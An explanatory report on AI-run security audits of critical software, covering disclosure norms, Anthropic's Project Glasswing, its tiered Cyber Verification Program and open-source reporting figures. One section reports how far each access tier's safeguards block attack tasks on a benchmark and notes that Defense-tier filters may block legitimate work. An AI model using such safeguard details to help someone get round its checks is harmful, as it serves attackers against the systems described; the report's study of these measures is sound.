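# AI-run security audits of critical software: who takes part and how the findings are disclosed

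## How software flaws are reported and fixed, and what AI audits change

In an AI-run security audit, an AI model does most of the work of searching software for security flaws. The model reads the source code, picks out places where an attacker could make the program misbehave, and often writes a test that demonstrates the flaw or a change that removes it. AI companies have run such audits on widely used software since 2025, and on a large scale since April 2026. Much of that software is open source, which means anyone may read and reuse the code. The maintainers, who are responsible for the project and its fixes, are often volunteers.

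A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do harm. Before finding one can protect anyone, someone has to check it, tell the right people, write a fix and install the fix on the machines that run the software. Until then, knowledge of the flaw is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. The customs for handling vulnerabilities during this period are decades older than the AI audit programmes, which have mostly built on them.

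### One flaw, from discovery to installation

A hypothetical software library, libtile, reads image files. Each file records the width of its image, and libtile uses that width to decide how much memory to reserve, without checking that the pixel data will fit. If the recorded width is too small, the program writes past the end of the reserved memory, and a skilled attacker may be able to use that error to take control of the program. A web browser, a phone and a hospital's scan viewer all contain copies of libtile.

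A researcher notices the missing check, either by reading the code or because a model flagged the line. This is a candidate finding, a possible flaw that nobody has verified, and only the researcher knows of it. To confirm it, she builds the library and makes a proof of vulnerability, in this case an image file that crashes the library. A crash is not yet an attack, and Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, notes that turning one of its typical reports into a practical attack takes substantial further work.

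Next she writes to the maintainers in private. The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from the Linux Foundation's security group, OpenSSF, advises projects to post an obvious contact address and keep each report within a small team. In a large project that means three to seven people, and in a project with five or fewer maintainers, perhaps all of them. The maintainers repeat her check, since some reports describe known problems and others are too vague to reproduce, and then decide how urgent the flaw is. If nobody answers, or if several companies' products contain the same mistake, she can bring in a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between finders and the affected parties. The best known is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

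The maintainers then have to write a fix in private. GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, lets them open a draft GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA) and work in a hidden copy of the project. OpenSSF recommends this but acknowledges that few people can review the change. When OpenSSF wrote its guide, the project's automatic tests also did not run on the hidden copy, so maintainers had to run them by hand. Maintainers also request a CVE number, a standard name for the flaw, from an organisation authorised to assign them. MITRE, which administers the scheme, assigns numbers for open-source projects that have no better-placed assigner.

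The browser maker and the phone maker would like to hear about the flaw before the public does, so that they can prepare their own updates, but telling them means more people know about it. Everyone told early observes an embargo, which CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* defines as an informal agreement to publish nothing until a set time. It is not a contract, and anyone may leave it. Embargoes fail more often the more people they include and the longer they run, so CERT/CC wants them to last between a few days and a few months. The Linux distributor Red Hat defends embargoes as giving defenders a temporary head start. OpenSSF thinks a project probably needs no list of early recipients unless many vendors (companies responsible for software products) depend on it. Google Project Zero does not share its reports with third parties by default, because it has seen leaks, slower patch releases and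 inconsistent choices about whom to include.

On release day the maintainers merge the fix into the public code and ship a new version. This effectively reveals the flaw, even if the change has an innocent description, because attackers study patches to learn what they repair. Google Project Zero treats a public source patch as usually equivalent to public disclosure. The maintainers also publish their advisory, the GHSA, on the project's GitHub page, and the CVE record goes into a catalogue that security teams consult. These notices give people a reason to install the patch. CERT/CC observes that installing patches takes effort and that people often avoid it unless they have a good reason, so a silent fix spreads less widely than one with a clear description.

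The hospital is still exposed, and in one respect it is worse off, because attackers can now read the fix. The patch gap is the time between when a fix is released and when users install it. Willis (2025), writing for Google Project Zero, distinguishes an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap", in which libtile has a fix but the phone maker has not yet built it into an update. The phone stays vulnerable until its owner receives and installs that update.

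This sequence is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The finder first tells the maintainer or vendor privately, and the public learns of the flaw after a fix is available or a deadline passes. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* places what users do after disclosure largely in a separate discipline, vulnerability management. A finder can therefore follow every rule of CVD while the hospital keeps running the old version.

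### Secrecy, publication and the 90-day deadline

Nothing in this sequence obliges the maintainers to finish it. People have long disagreed about what a finder should do when they don't, and Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) describes both sides fairly. Under "responsible disclosure", the finder tells only the vendor and publishes once the vendor has dealt with the flaw, so that users face no extra risk while they wait. "Full disclosure" means telling everyone at once. Its supporters argue that attackers may already be using the flaw, so users deserve the chance to protect themselves, and that publicity makes vendors hurry. One reader commented on the post that only a knowledgeable administrator who is free to change settings without testing them can act on such a warning. That seems right, and it makes pressure on vendors the stronger argument for publishing.

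Google's own complaint was that vendors had used the word "responsible" to put off fixes, sometimes for years, while attackers rediscovered the same flaws with the same tools. Partly for that reason many people now prefer the more neutral "coordinated". (Google Project Zero uses "coordinated" more narrowly, for the older arrangement in which the vendor alone sets the date.)

A disclosure deadline is a compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. The finder reports the flaw privately and sets a date for publishing the details, by default whether or not a fix exists. Duo Security's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* describes an early version, the RFPolicy of 2000, which gave vendors five working days to reply to a report. In October 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced that CERT/CC would publish flaws 45 days after they were reported, whether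 or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases. In 2010, Google proposed an upper bound of 60 days for critical flaws in widely deployed software. Project Zero then adopted a 90-day deadline, which Google (2015) extended to the whole company.

Google justified Project Zero's 90-day deadline by comparison with other deadlines, not by calculation. CERT/CC allowed 45 days, Yahoo 90, and ZDI, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, 120. Google called its own deadline "middle-of-the-road" and reasonable for the industry at the time. Of the 154 Project Zero bugs fixed by then, vendors had fixed 85% within 90 days. The same announcement added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled. Since 2021, Project Zero has also allowed for the patch gap by holding back the details for 30 days after a fix that arrives on time. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting,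 the deadline is seven days.

Vendors have mostly met the deadline since then. Of 1,927 flaws that Google Project Zero counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The other 60 became public without a patch. Under the earlier arrangement, which had no deadline, many fixes took over six months and some never came. However, Google compiled these figures about its own policy, and Project Zero itself says that some vendors have moved its reports ahead of other people's, which can delay fixes for the flaws those people report.

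Project Zero also answers the worry that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers users. Its reports usually describe only one of several flaws that an attacker would need to combine, and anyone able to supply the rest could probably have managed without the report. A patch also tends to follow soon after a missed deadline. The argument holds only for small numbers, as Project Zero makes explicit by referring to "a handful" of unfixed cases, and sixty in ten years is few enough. As it stands, the argument would not apply to a finder with thousands of reports outstanding.

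CERT/CC has never thought that one disclosure deadline could suit every case. Its *Disclosure Timing* lists active exploitation and an unresponsive vendor among the reasons to publish early. Reasons to wait include a vendor making honest progress on a hard problem, or a flaw in critical infrastructure. CERT/CC also warns that every embargo depends on people outside it. For example, someone else who notices libtile's missing check has not agreed to keep it secret.

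People disagree about whether to announce even that a flaw exists. Since July 2025 Project Zero has announced, within about a week of each report, which vendor and product it concerns and when the deadline falls, so that companies further down the supply chain can prepare. Willis calls this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". CERT/CC advises "Don't tease", because knowing that some feature of a product contains a flaw can be enough for a skilled person to find it. Project Zero's policy conflicts with this advice less than it seems to, since it names the product but not the feature. But an attacker who knows the product only has to search it for the flaw, and AI models are making that search easier.

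Ninety days was still the usual disclosure deadline well into 2026. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists reports made to Apple on 30 October 2026 with deadlines of 28 January 2027. Shorter deadlines were announced in November 2026, days after those reports were made.

### What makes an audit programme different

Software owners were using bug bounties, commercial scanners and one-off audits to find flaws long before AI companies offered to help. In a bug bounty, an organisation pays outsiders for finding flaws in its products. The outsiders bring their own tools, and the organisation sets the terms. CERT/CC notes that many bounties work like non-disclosure agreements. A finder who publishes early may lose the reward or, in some programmes, a promise of protection from legal action. Customers run commercial scanners on their own code and keep the results. In a one-off audit,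 a client hires specialists to examine a project for a fixed period and report at the end.

In an AI audit programme such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the AI company selects the participants, supplies the model and sets rules for the findings, and it may do so across hundreds of projects it does not own. Among the roles CERT/CC defines, the company can be both finder and reporter, and sometimes nearly a coordinator, though without a coordinator's neutrality. It can also come to know of many unfixed flaws in other people's software at once, which bounty hunters and hired auditors normally do not.

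### When candidates arrive faster than people can check them

The rules of CVD developed when finding a flaw took an expert days or weeks, so reports arrived slowly. Suppose libtile's volunteers can check and fix ten reports a week, in order of arrival, and someone with a capable model starts sending fifty. The queue grows by forty a week and during the fourth week passes 130 reports, which is thirteen weeks' work. Every report after that will reach its 90-day deadline before the volunteers get to it. The deadline pushed vendors who could have worked faster, but these volunteers can't, so it only determines when their unfixed flaws become public.

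*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects that have already faced versions of this problem. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, closed their bug bounty after AI-written submissions overwhelmed reviewers with unconfirmed findings. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a video library, complained that Google was sending them "CVE slop", meaning valid bugs without patches. The two cases call for different remedies. A more accurate model, or a human reviewer who confirmed each finding before it was submitted, would have prevented curl's problem. The reports FFmpeg received were already accurate, and a more accurate model would only have produced more of them.

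The best measurements of finding, proving and patching as separate jobs come from the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams entered with systems meant to do all three, and seven reached the final in August 2025. The rules of the final forbade human help, according to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025). Organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of these and patched 43, at about $152 per task. (DARPA first gave the total as 70, so percentages based on that figure are too low.) The systems also found unplanted flaws. DARPA counted 18, with 11 patches. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later counted 25, with 12 patches, and describe private reports to maintainers under the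 usual 90-day window. Team Atlanta won, and all seven teams released their code. Chin and colleagues found that by March 2026 hardly anyone outside the original teams could use it, because the systems depended on a cloud set-up that had closed after the final. The winning system alone needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin's group, which overlaps with Team Atlanta, rebuilt it to run locally and found ten new bugs in eight projects, including three of high severity.

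In the final, one system, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single planted flaw. Each file may well have crashed the program, but a maintainer who received them all would have learned of only one bug. Sorting duplicates can also hide separate bugs. Some systems grouped crashes too coarsely and counted five separate errors in one function as fewer.

Mistakes in patching were harder to see. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding agents the planted flaws, with proofs and crash reports, and automatically checked that the patched program built, that the proof no longer worked and that the existing tests passed. Two experts then read the patches that had passed, and judged 20 of one agent's 53 wrong and 26 of the other's 57. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and one made an image library compute the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The top two systems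 in the final did better, with roughly a fifth or a sixth of their patches wrong. The two coding agents ran on a model from February 2025, and newer models very likely make fewer such mistakes. But the checks are as much a weakness as the model, because a project's tests cover only what its developers thought to test. Someone who knows the code, usually the maintainer with the queue, still has to read the patch.

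The competition required only a correct patch, so competitors did not have to persuade a phone maker to ship it or a hospital to install it. A model that writes a fix in minutes does little to shorten either delay. Such models may also make the delays more dangerous, because a model that can find a flaw in source code can also read a public fix and work out what it repairs, which would help an attacker target systems that don't have the fix yet.

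## Who takes part in Project Glasswing and on what terms

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to its best models for finding vulnerabilities, so that they can fix important software before attackers have comparable models. It started on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic had decided not to release publicly. About 50 organisations took part at first, and about 200 after an expansion in June. In October, Anthropic merged the programme into the larger Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access.

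### The launch terms

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model, but the announcement does not name them. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks.

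Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because, over a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video library FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. The maintainers had patched the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws by the time of the announcement. Anthropic expected other developers to build comparable models soon (in June it guessed 6 to 12 months) and wanted to give the partners a head start.

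Partners received access to the model and credits to run it. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits across the named partners and the additional participants, to cover "substantial usage" during the preview. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word). At those prices, $100 million buys 4 trillion tokens of input or 800 billion of output. Since the credits pay only for Anthropic's own model, they probably cost the company less than equal cash grants would. Anthropic gave much less in cash, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to OpenSSF and its sister project Alpha-Omega, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects.

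Partners may scan their own systems and open-source software. Anthropic expected them to look for vulnerabilities in source code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, secure devices such as laptops and servers, and carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks that the system's owner has authorised.

Partners owe little in return, as far as the announcement shows. They are to share information and best practices with one another "to the extent they're able", and the announcement sets no deadline for fixing what they find. Anthropic itself made a firmer commitment to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and, where it could disclose them, on the vulnerabilities fixed. It published *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) on 22 May, 45 days after the announcement. The update gives only totals and a few examples, because Anthropic thought fuller details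 of the partners' findings would put users at risk until patches were widely installed.

### Confidentiality, and the change in May

For about the first five weeks, partners worked under a policy that, according to Quartz (2026), required them to keep the model's findings inside the programme. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, reproduced in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). He had learned that participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement that stopped them from sharing critical vulnerabilities with any other organisation. He argued that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones that run similar software, because some of those might never get access themselves, or might lack the money and skill to use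 it.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA," but the agreements that partners signed did contain confidentiality protections. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that the partners had asked for these protections because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them. A company that has just learned of several hundred serious flaws in its product has good reason to keep that quiet until it has fixed them, and attackers could use even a public list of members to identify companies likely to have unfixed flaws.

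Such a rule causes problems when several organisations use the same code. Suppose the phone maker from the earlier example had joined Glasswing and found the missing check in libtile. It could have repaired its own copy, but the browser and the hospital's scan viewer contain the same mistake, and only libtile's maintainers can correct the version that everyone else copies. If the phone maker had to keep the finding inside the programme, its own patch might have been the first public clue to the flaw, before anyone else knew to fix it. It is unclear whether the first agreements were that strict. Such a restriction would have been odd in a programme that invited partners to scan open-source software. But when Anthropic revised the terms, it named open-source maintainers among the people partners could now inform, so presumably at least some partners had been unsure whether they were allowed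 to tell them.

In the week before 18 May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their membership and share findings, best practices, tools and code from the programme. They may share these with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media or the public, provided they follow the usual norms of responsible disclosure. Partners decide for themselves whether to share.

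Anthropic said it made the change because the programme had matured and wider sharing would do more for defence. Gottheimer's office presents the change as a response to his letter, which Anthropic's statement to Reuters does not mention. Tech Brew, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, adds that 90-day disclosure deadlines were already running and that rivals and government agencies were watching. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* points out that Anthropic could have become a bottleneck because it was at the centre of every disclosure. These explanations are compatible, and the risk of a bottleneck would have existed even without political pressure, since 50 organisations finding hundreds of serious flaws each could hardly route every warning through one company.

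The looser terms raise the risk of a leak. CERT/CC warns that embargoes fail more often as more people join them, and this applies to Gottheimer's utility as well. If the utility tells fifty smaller utilities about an unfixed flaw, a leak from any of them could help someone attack all fifty-one. Gottheimer accepted that recipients need some vetting, and Anthropic left that judgement to each partner.

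### Who joined in June, and which members are public

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic announced about 150 new members from more than 15 countries. Many work in industries that the first group barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many, including some nonprofits, are vendors whose code other organisations and governments depend on.

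The announcement also gives the clearest public statement of how Anthropic chose members. A successful attack on each member's code could be catastrophic, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic did not explain how it made these estimates. Because the figure applies only to most members, it describes the group better than it works as an entry rule. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they received access, but the announcement does not list those requirements. Anthropic consulted the US government and others when planning the expansion. By August, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*, it was adding more members alongside US government partners, with a focus on critical infrastructure.

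Anthropic has not published a full list of members. Beyond the eleven launch partners, some are known because Anthropic has mentioned them, such as Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of internet traffic, and others because they advertise their membership. Tanium's *Glasswing*, a sales page for its security products, says that Tanium is testing Mythos on its own production code through the programme. Press reports name a few more. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access. Analytics Insight, a less reliable source, adds the identity-management company Okta and the Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom. The Wall Street Journal, according to Tech Brew, counted the Pentagon among the early members.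 Babu describes the Pentagon's position in May as awkward because it was using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the US government while hurrying to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

All this accounts for perhaps twenty of roughly 200 organisations. Nor has Anthropic said which organisations it turned down.

Membership does not guarantee uninterrupted access. In 2026 the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and to Fable 5, a related model for the general public. According to SecurityWeek, Fable 5 blocks security work that could help attackers as well as defenders.

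In August Anthropic also began to extend some of the model's benefits to organisations outside the programme. It was working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into tools that hospitals, utilities and banks already use. Users of these tools never write to the model themselves. The tool runs it in the background and returns a fixed kind of output, such as a list of suggested patches. Anthropic reasoned that direct, unrestricted access is riskiest, and that a patch or an alert is much less useful to an attacker. Claude Security, its code-scanning product for business customers, switched to Mythos 5 on the same principle. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their projects.

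### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

The October merger joined two schemes that had run side by side for six months. Glasswing gave a small group access to Mythos. The original Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams the weaker Opus and Sonnet models with some safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that by October the models on general sale had filters that block most cybersecurity work, which can be relaxed for approved users. In April Anthropic had controlled the risk mainly by deciding who could use the model at all, whereas under the new programme it also decides what each user may do with it.

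An access tier is a level of permission that sets which security tasks a verified user may give a model. The current rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, describe three:

| Tier | Work allowed | Who may apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
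| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models. Only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos in April, but an independent researcher can now apply to use a newer version by showing a passport, describing their security work and taking a selfie if asked. That researcher's account has tighter filters than a professional attack team's. Some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, are off limits to everyone.

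Applicants for Red Team Access must show that they do security testing professionally. A penetration-testing firm can present a recognised accreditation or a recent CVE credit in its own name. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two certified testers, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. A company's in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over each target approves every test in advance. An organisation applying for Specialized Access must show that it has authority to test systems such as power grids, flight software or interbank transfers, and explain what it cannot do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government.

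The security requirements, unpublished in June, are now fairly detailed. Organisations with Defense Access need multi-factor authentication and must replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, long-lived keys will no longer work and these organisations will need phishing-resistant authentication. The Red Team tier already requires such authentication, along with company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. Organisations attest to most of this themselves, though Anthropic's developer console enforces some of it. An organisation that exceeds its user limit there loses access in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit.

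In return for access, members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data to check for misuse, and human reviewers may examine conversations that automatic filters flag. This matters more here than in an ordinary software contract because the conversations may contain working descriptions of flaws the member has not yet fixed. Organisations already exempt from data retention keep that exemption for internal work, and Anthropic plans to let eligible members store the data in cloud systems they control. Approval covers only work on a member's own code, products and systems, plus bug bounties and independent disclosure work. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service.

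Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, according to the updated launch page and Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. This tier doesn't obviously suit them. In its published rules, Anthropic describes it as a tier for teams that attack power grids and flight systems with permission, and advises most infrastructure operators that they don't need it. A browser maker or open-source foundation that joined Glasswing to search its own code does quite different work, and Microsoft or Google could easily have more than 25 people on it. The rules contain no separate criteria or user limit for former Glasswing members. Anthropic may have agreed exceptions with them in private, or it may expect most of their staff to work in the lower tiers, as it advises for organisations with several levels of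 approval.

Anthropic compared the access tiers using CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage cyberattacks. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks. The safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for ordinary users. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards. Published accounts give no result for Specialized Access.

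The big difference is between Defense Access and Red Team Access. A stolen Defense account would be of limited use for running a complete attack, while a stolen Red Team account would be about as useful as an unprotected model, at least for attacks like those in the benchmark. The background checks and device rules for Red Team Access therefore seem proportionate. But every task in the test was an attack, so the results don't show how often Defense Access blocks legitimate work, which Anthropic warns approved users will sometimes happen. The reported results are also for Opus 5.5, though members can use Mythos 5.1 too.

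According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, the Red Team tier still blocks actions that could cause physical harm or mass disruption, such as deploying ransomware. The safeguards blocked nothing in that tier during the test, so either the 50 tasks included no such action or the block failed. The first seems more likely, in which case the test did not cover this safeguard.

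### What partners have found

Anthropic reported in its update that by 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, the 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Most had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

The update gives only a few results for individual companies. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. Palo Alto Networks shipped a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. Microsoft expected the number of its new patches to "continue trending larger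 for some time", and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Cisco published the specification for a system like the one it uses to evaluate code, so that others could build their own. The model also helped an unnamed partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

Anthropic selected these examples, and they measure different things. More patches in a release could mean more flaws found, faster repairs, or both. Cloudflare's numbers give the best sense of scale because they separate the serious flaws, only one in five, from the rest. The overall total is harder to interpret because the update does not say who rated the partners' flaws. This matters because in Anthropic's separate scan of open-source projects, reviewers agreed with only 62.4% of the high or critical ratings by Mythos Preview that they checked.

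The October figure is much larger. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scanning found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of these, about a quarter, had so far been rated high or critical. The partner figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, so Anthropic called it a probable undercount and expected "the true impact to be at least five times higher" (quoted in The Hacker News).

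Five times the partners' total of 129,000 verified vulnerabilities would be about 645,000. If Anthropic meant only the serious ones, the estimate would be about 165,000. Both estimates assume that partners who did not answer the survey found flaws in similar numbers. That may be wrong, because a company that hardly used its credits is less likely to reply than one that scanned millions of lines of code and found thousands of bugs. The 129,000 is a reasonable minimum if the partners' checks were sound, but the multiplier is a guess by Anthropic, which sells the model.

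It is also unclear how many of these flaws have been fixed. Todd reports that fewer than half of the partners in the survey disclosed how many they had patched. The others may have good reasons, such as not wanting to reveal how many known flaws remain in their products. But the number of flaws fixed is the programme's most important result, because finding a flaw protects users only if it is then fixed.

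### Why outsiders cannot check the partners' figures

*Glasswing* (2026), from the German publication KIberblick, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the work, because flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own software and patch silently do not appear in Anthropic's public records. A company that finds a flaw in its own software does not have to report it to an outside maintainer or meet a disclosure deadline, and no outside researcher is waiting to publish it. These steps normally leave a trace, but without them the company can fix the code and include the change in its next routine update.

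When a company fixes a flaw in software that customers install, a specialist can compare the old and new versions and sometimes work out what changed. The comparison doesn't show whether the company found the flaw with Mythos, or how many similar flaws it decided to leave for later. If the flaw is in a service that runs on the company's own servers, as many of Cloudflare's systems do, customers don't receive an update to examine.

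CVE records give a rough idea of how much is not public. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a company that sells vulnerability data, traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic by 9 November and put them at roughly 0.5% of all those published in 2026, which implies a worldwide total of around 90,000. The surveyed partners alone reported 129,000 verified flaws in four months, so even if every CVE record of the year had come from Glasswing, tens of thousands of those flaws would have no record of their own. Some may be waiting for a fix, some records may cover several flaws, and many flaws in private systems would never receive a CVE number. The gap does not show that the partners' number is wrong, but it does mean that outsiders could not confirm the number by counting CVE records.

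Anthropic's reports to open-source projects are easier to check. It publishes a ledger of cryptographic fingerprints of reports that are still secret. When a report becomes public, anyone can verify that it matches the earlier entry, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*. Partners could do something similar by publishing a fingerprint of each finding now and the report after the fix. But a ledger would still disclose how many flaws each company had found and when, and some partners might be as reluctant to publish that as the flaws themselves. Mozilla's count is easier to examine than most because Firefox is open source and outsiders can read its code changes.

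Two days after the October figures came out, Anthropic (2026) announced a wider "Cyber Mission". It acknowledged that partners had found many vulnerabilities but said "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The mission includes sending engineers to work on site with the people who protect the control systems of power grids, water supplies and transport networks.

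## How Anthropic reports flaws in open-source software

Besides supplying the Glasswing partners, Anthropic searches open-source software itself, and by May 2026 it had scanned more than 1,000 projects. It publishes running totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and the update of 2 November 2026 covers a year of findings. The dashboard also includes the ledger of fingerprints, which has an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

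### From candidate to advisory

The process starts when a Claude model produces a crash or flags code as possibly vulnerable. Anthropic counts each distinct crash or flag as a candidate before anyone has looked at it. The candidate can then reach the maintainers with or without an independent check.

Anthropic sends each candidate flaw to one of six outside security firms to check. The firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and reassesses its severity. If the flaw is real, the reviewers look for an existing fix and write a report for the maintainers. Critical and high-severity flaws get priority.

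Anthropic sends other findings straight to the maintainers when they ask for unreviewed findings, and in some other cases that the dashboard does not describe. These reports may contain false positives, which the maintainers have to filter out themselves.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets the rules for reporting flaws in open-source software, and in closed-source software that Anthropic has permission to test. It says that reports "generally" reflect findings that a human researcher has reviewed and confirmed. Anthropic labels reports that began with an AI model. If its tools have produced a possible patch, the report includes it, labeled with its origin, and Anthropic offers to help turn it into one fit for release. The patch label is useful because model-written patches can pass every automated test and still be wrong, as Zhang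 and colleagues found.

The policy also limits how fast Anthropic sends reports. Before sending many findings to one project, Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with it, except for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Anthropic reported in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. An agreed pace keeps the maintainers' queue from growing, but the other findings wait at Anthropic. Maintainers don't know about these findings, and the disclosure deadlines for them haven't started.

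When the same mistake appears in many projects, Anthropic aims to tell all affected maintainers before the finding becomes public. When it disagrees with a maintainer about a flaw's severity, it generally accepts the maintainer's view, unless there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw. It takes unanswered reports to an outside coordinator.

After a report goes out, the remaining steps are up to the maintainers. They may acknowledge it, release a patch and publish an advisory. Anthropic lets them decide whether to publish an advisory, and some have released fixes without one.

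One of the reported flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an attack that forged certificates, the files browsers use to tell real websites from imitations, so a fake bank site could have looked legitimate. The maintainers patched the flaw, which has a CVE record and a critical rating. The dashboard lists 13 published CVE records for wolfSSL, including this one, which gives some idea of how much work the scanning can create for a single project.

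### How many findings survive each step

The totals for 2 November 2026 look like a funnel, but the percentages do not all measure the same thing.

| Step | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of reviewed |
| Reported through the firms | 1,862 | 31.0% of confirmed |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | 10.2% of candidates the firms had not reviewed |
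| Reported in total | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reported |

The 16.8% measures how much reviewing the firms have had time for, not how good the candidates are. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the work as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". The backlog is growing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives 5,008 reviewed findings for 26 August, so the firms reviewed about 20 a day between then and 2 November, while the models added about 170 candidates a day. Some 28,400 candidates had been neither reviewed nor reported by November. At 20 a day, the firms would need almost four years to review them, even if the models found nothing more.

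The 94.2% is the true positive rate, the share of reviewed candidates that the firms judged real. KIberblick points out that the firms reviewed only about 17% of all candidates. Anthropic sends the apparently more serious candidates first, so the rate for the others could be quite different.

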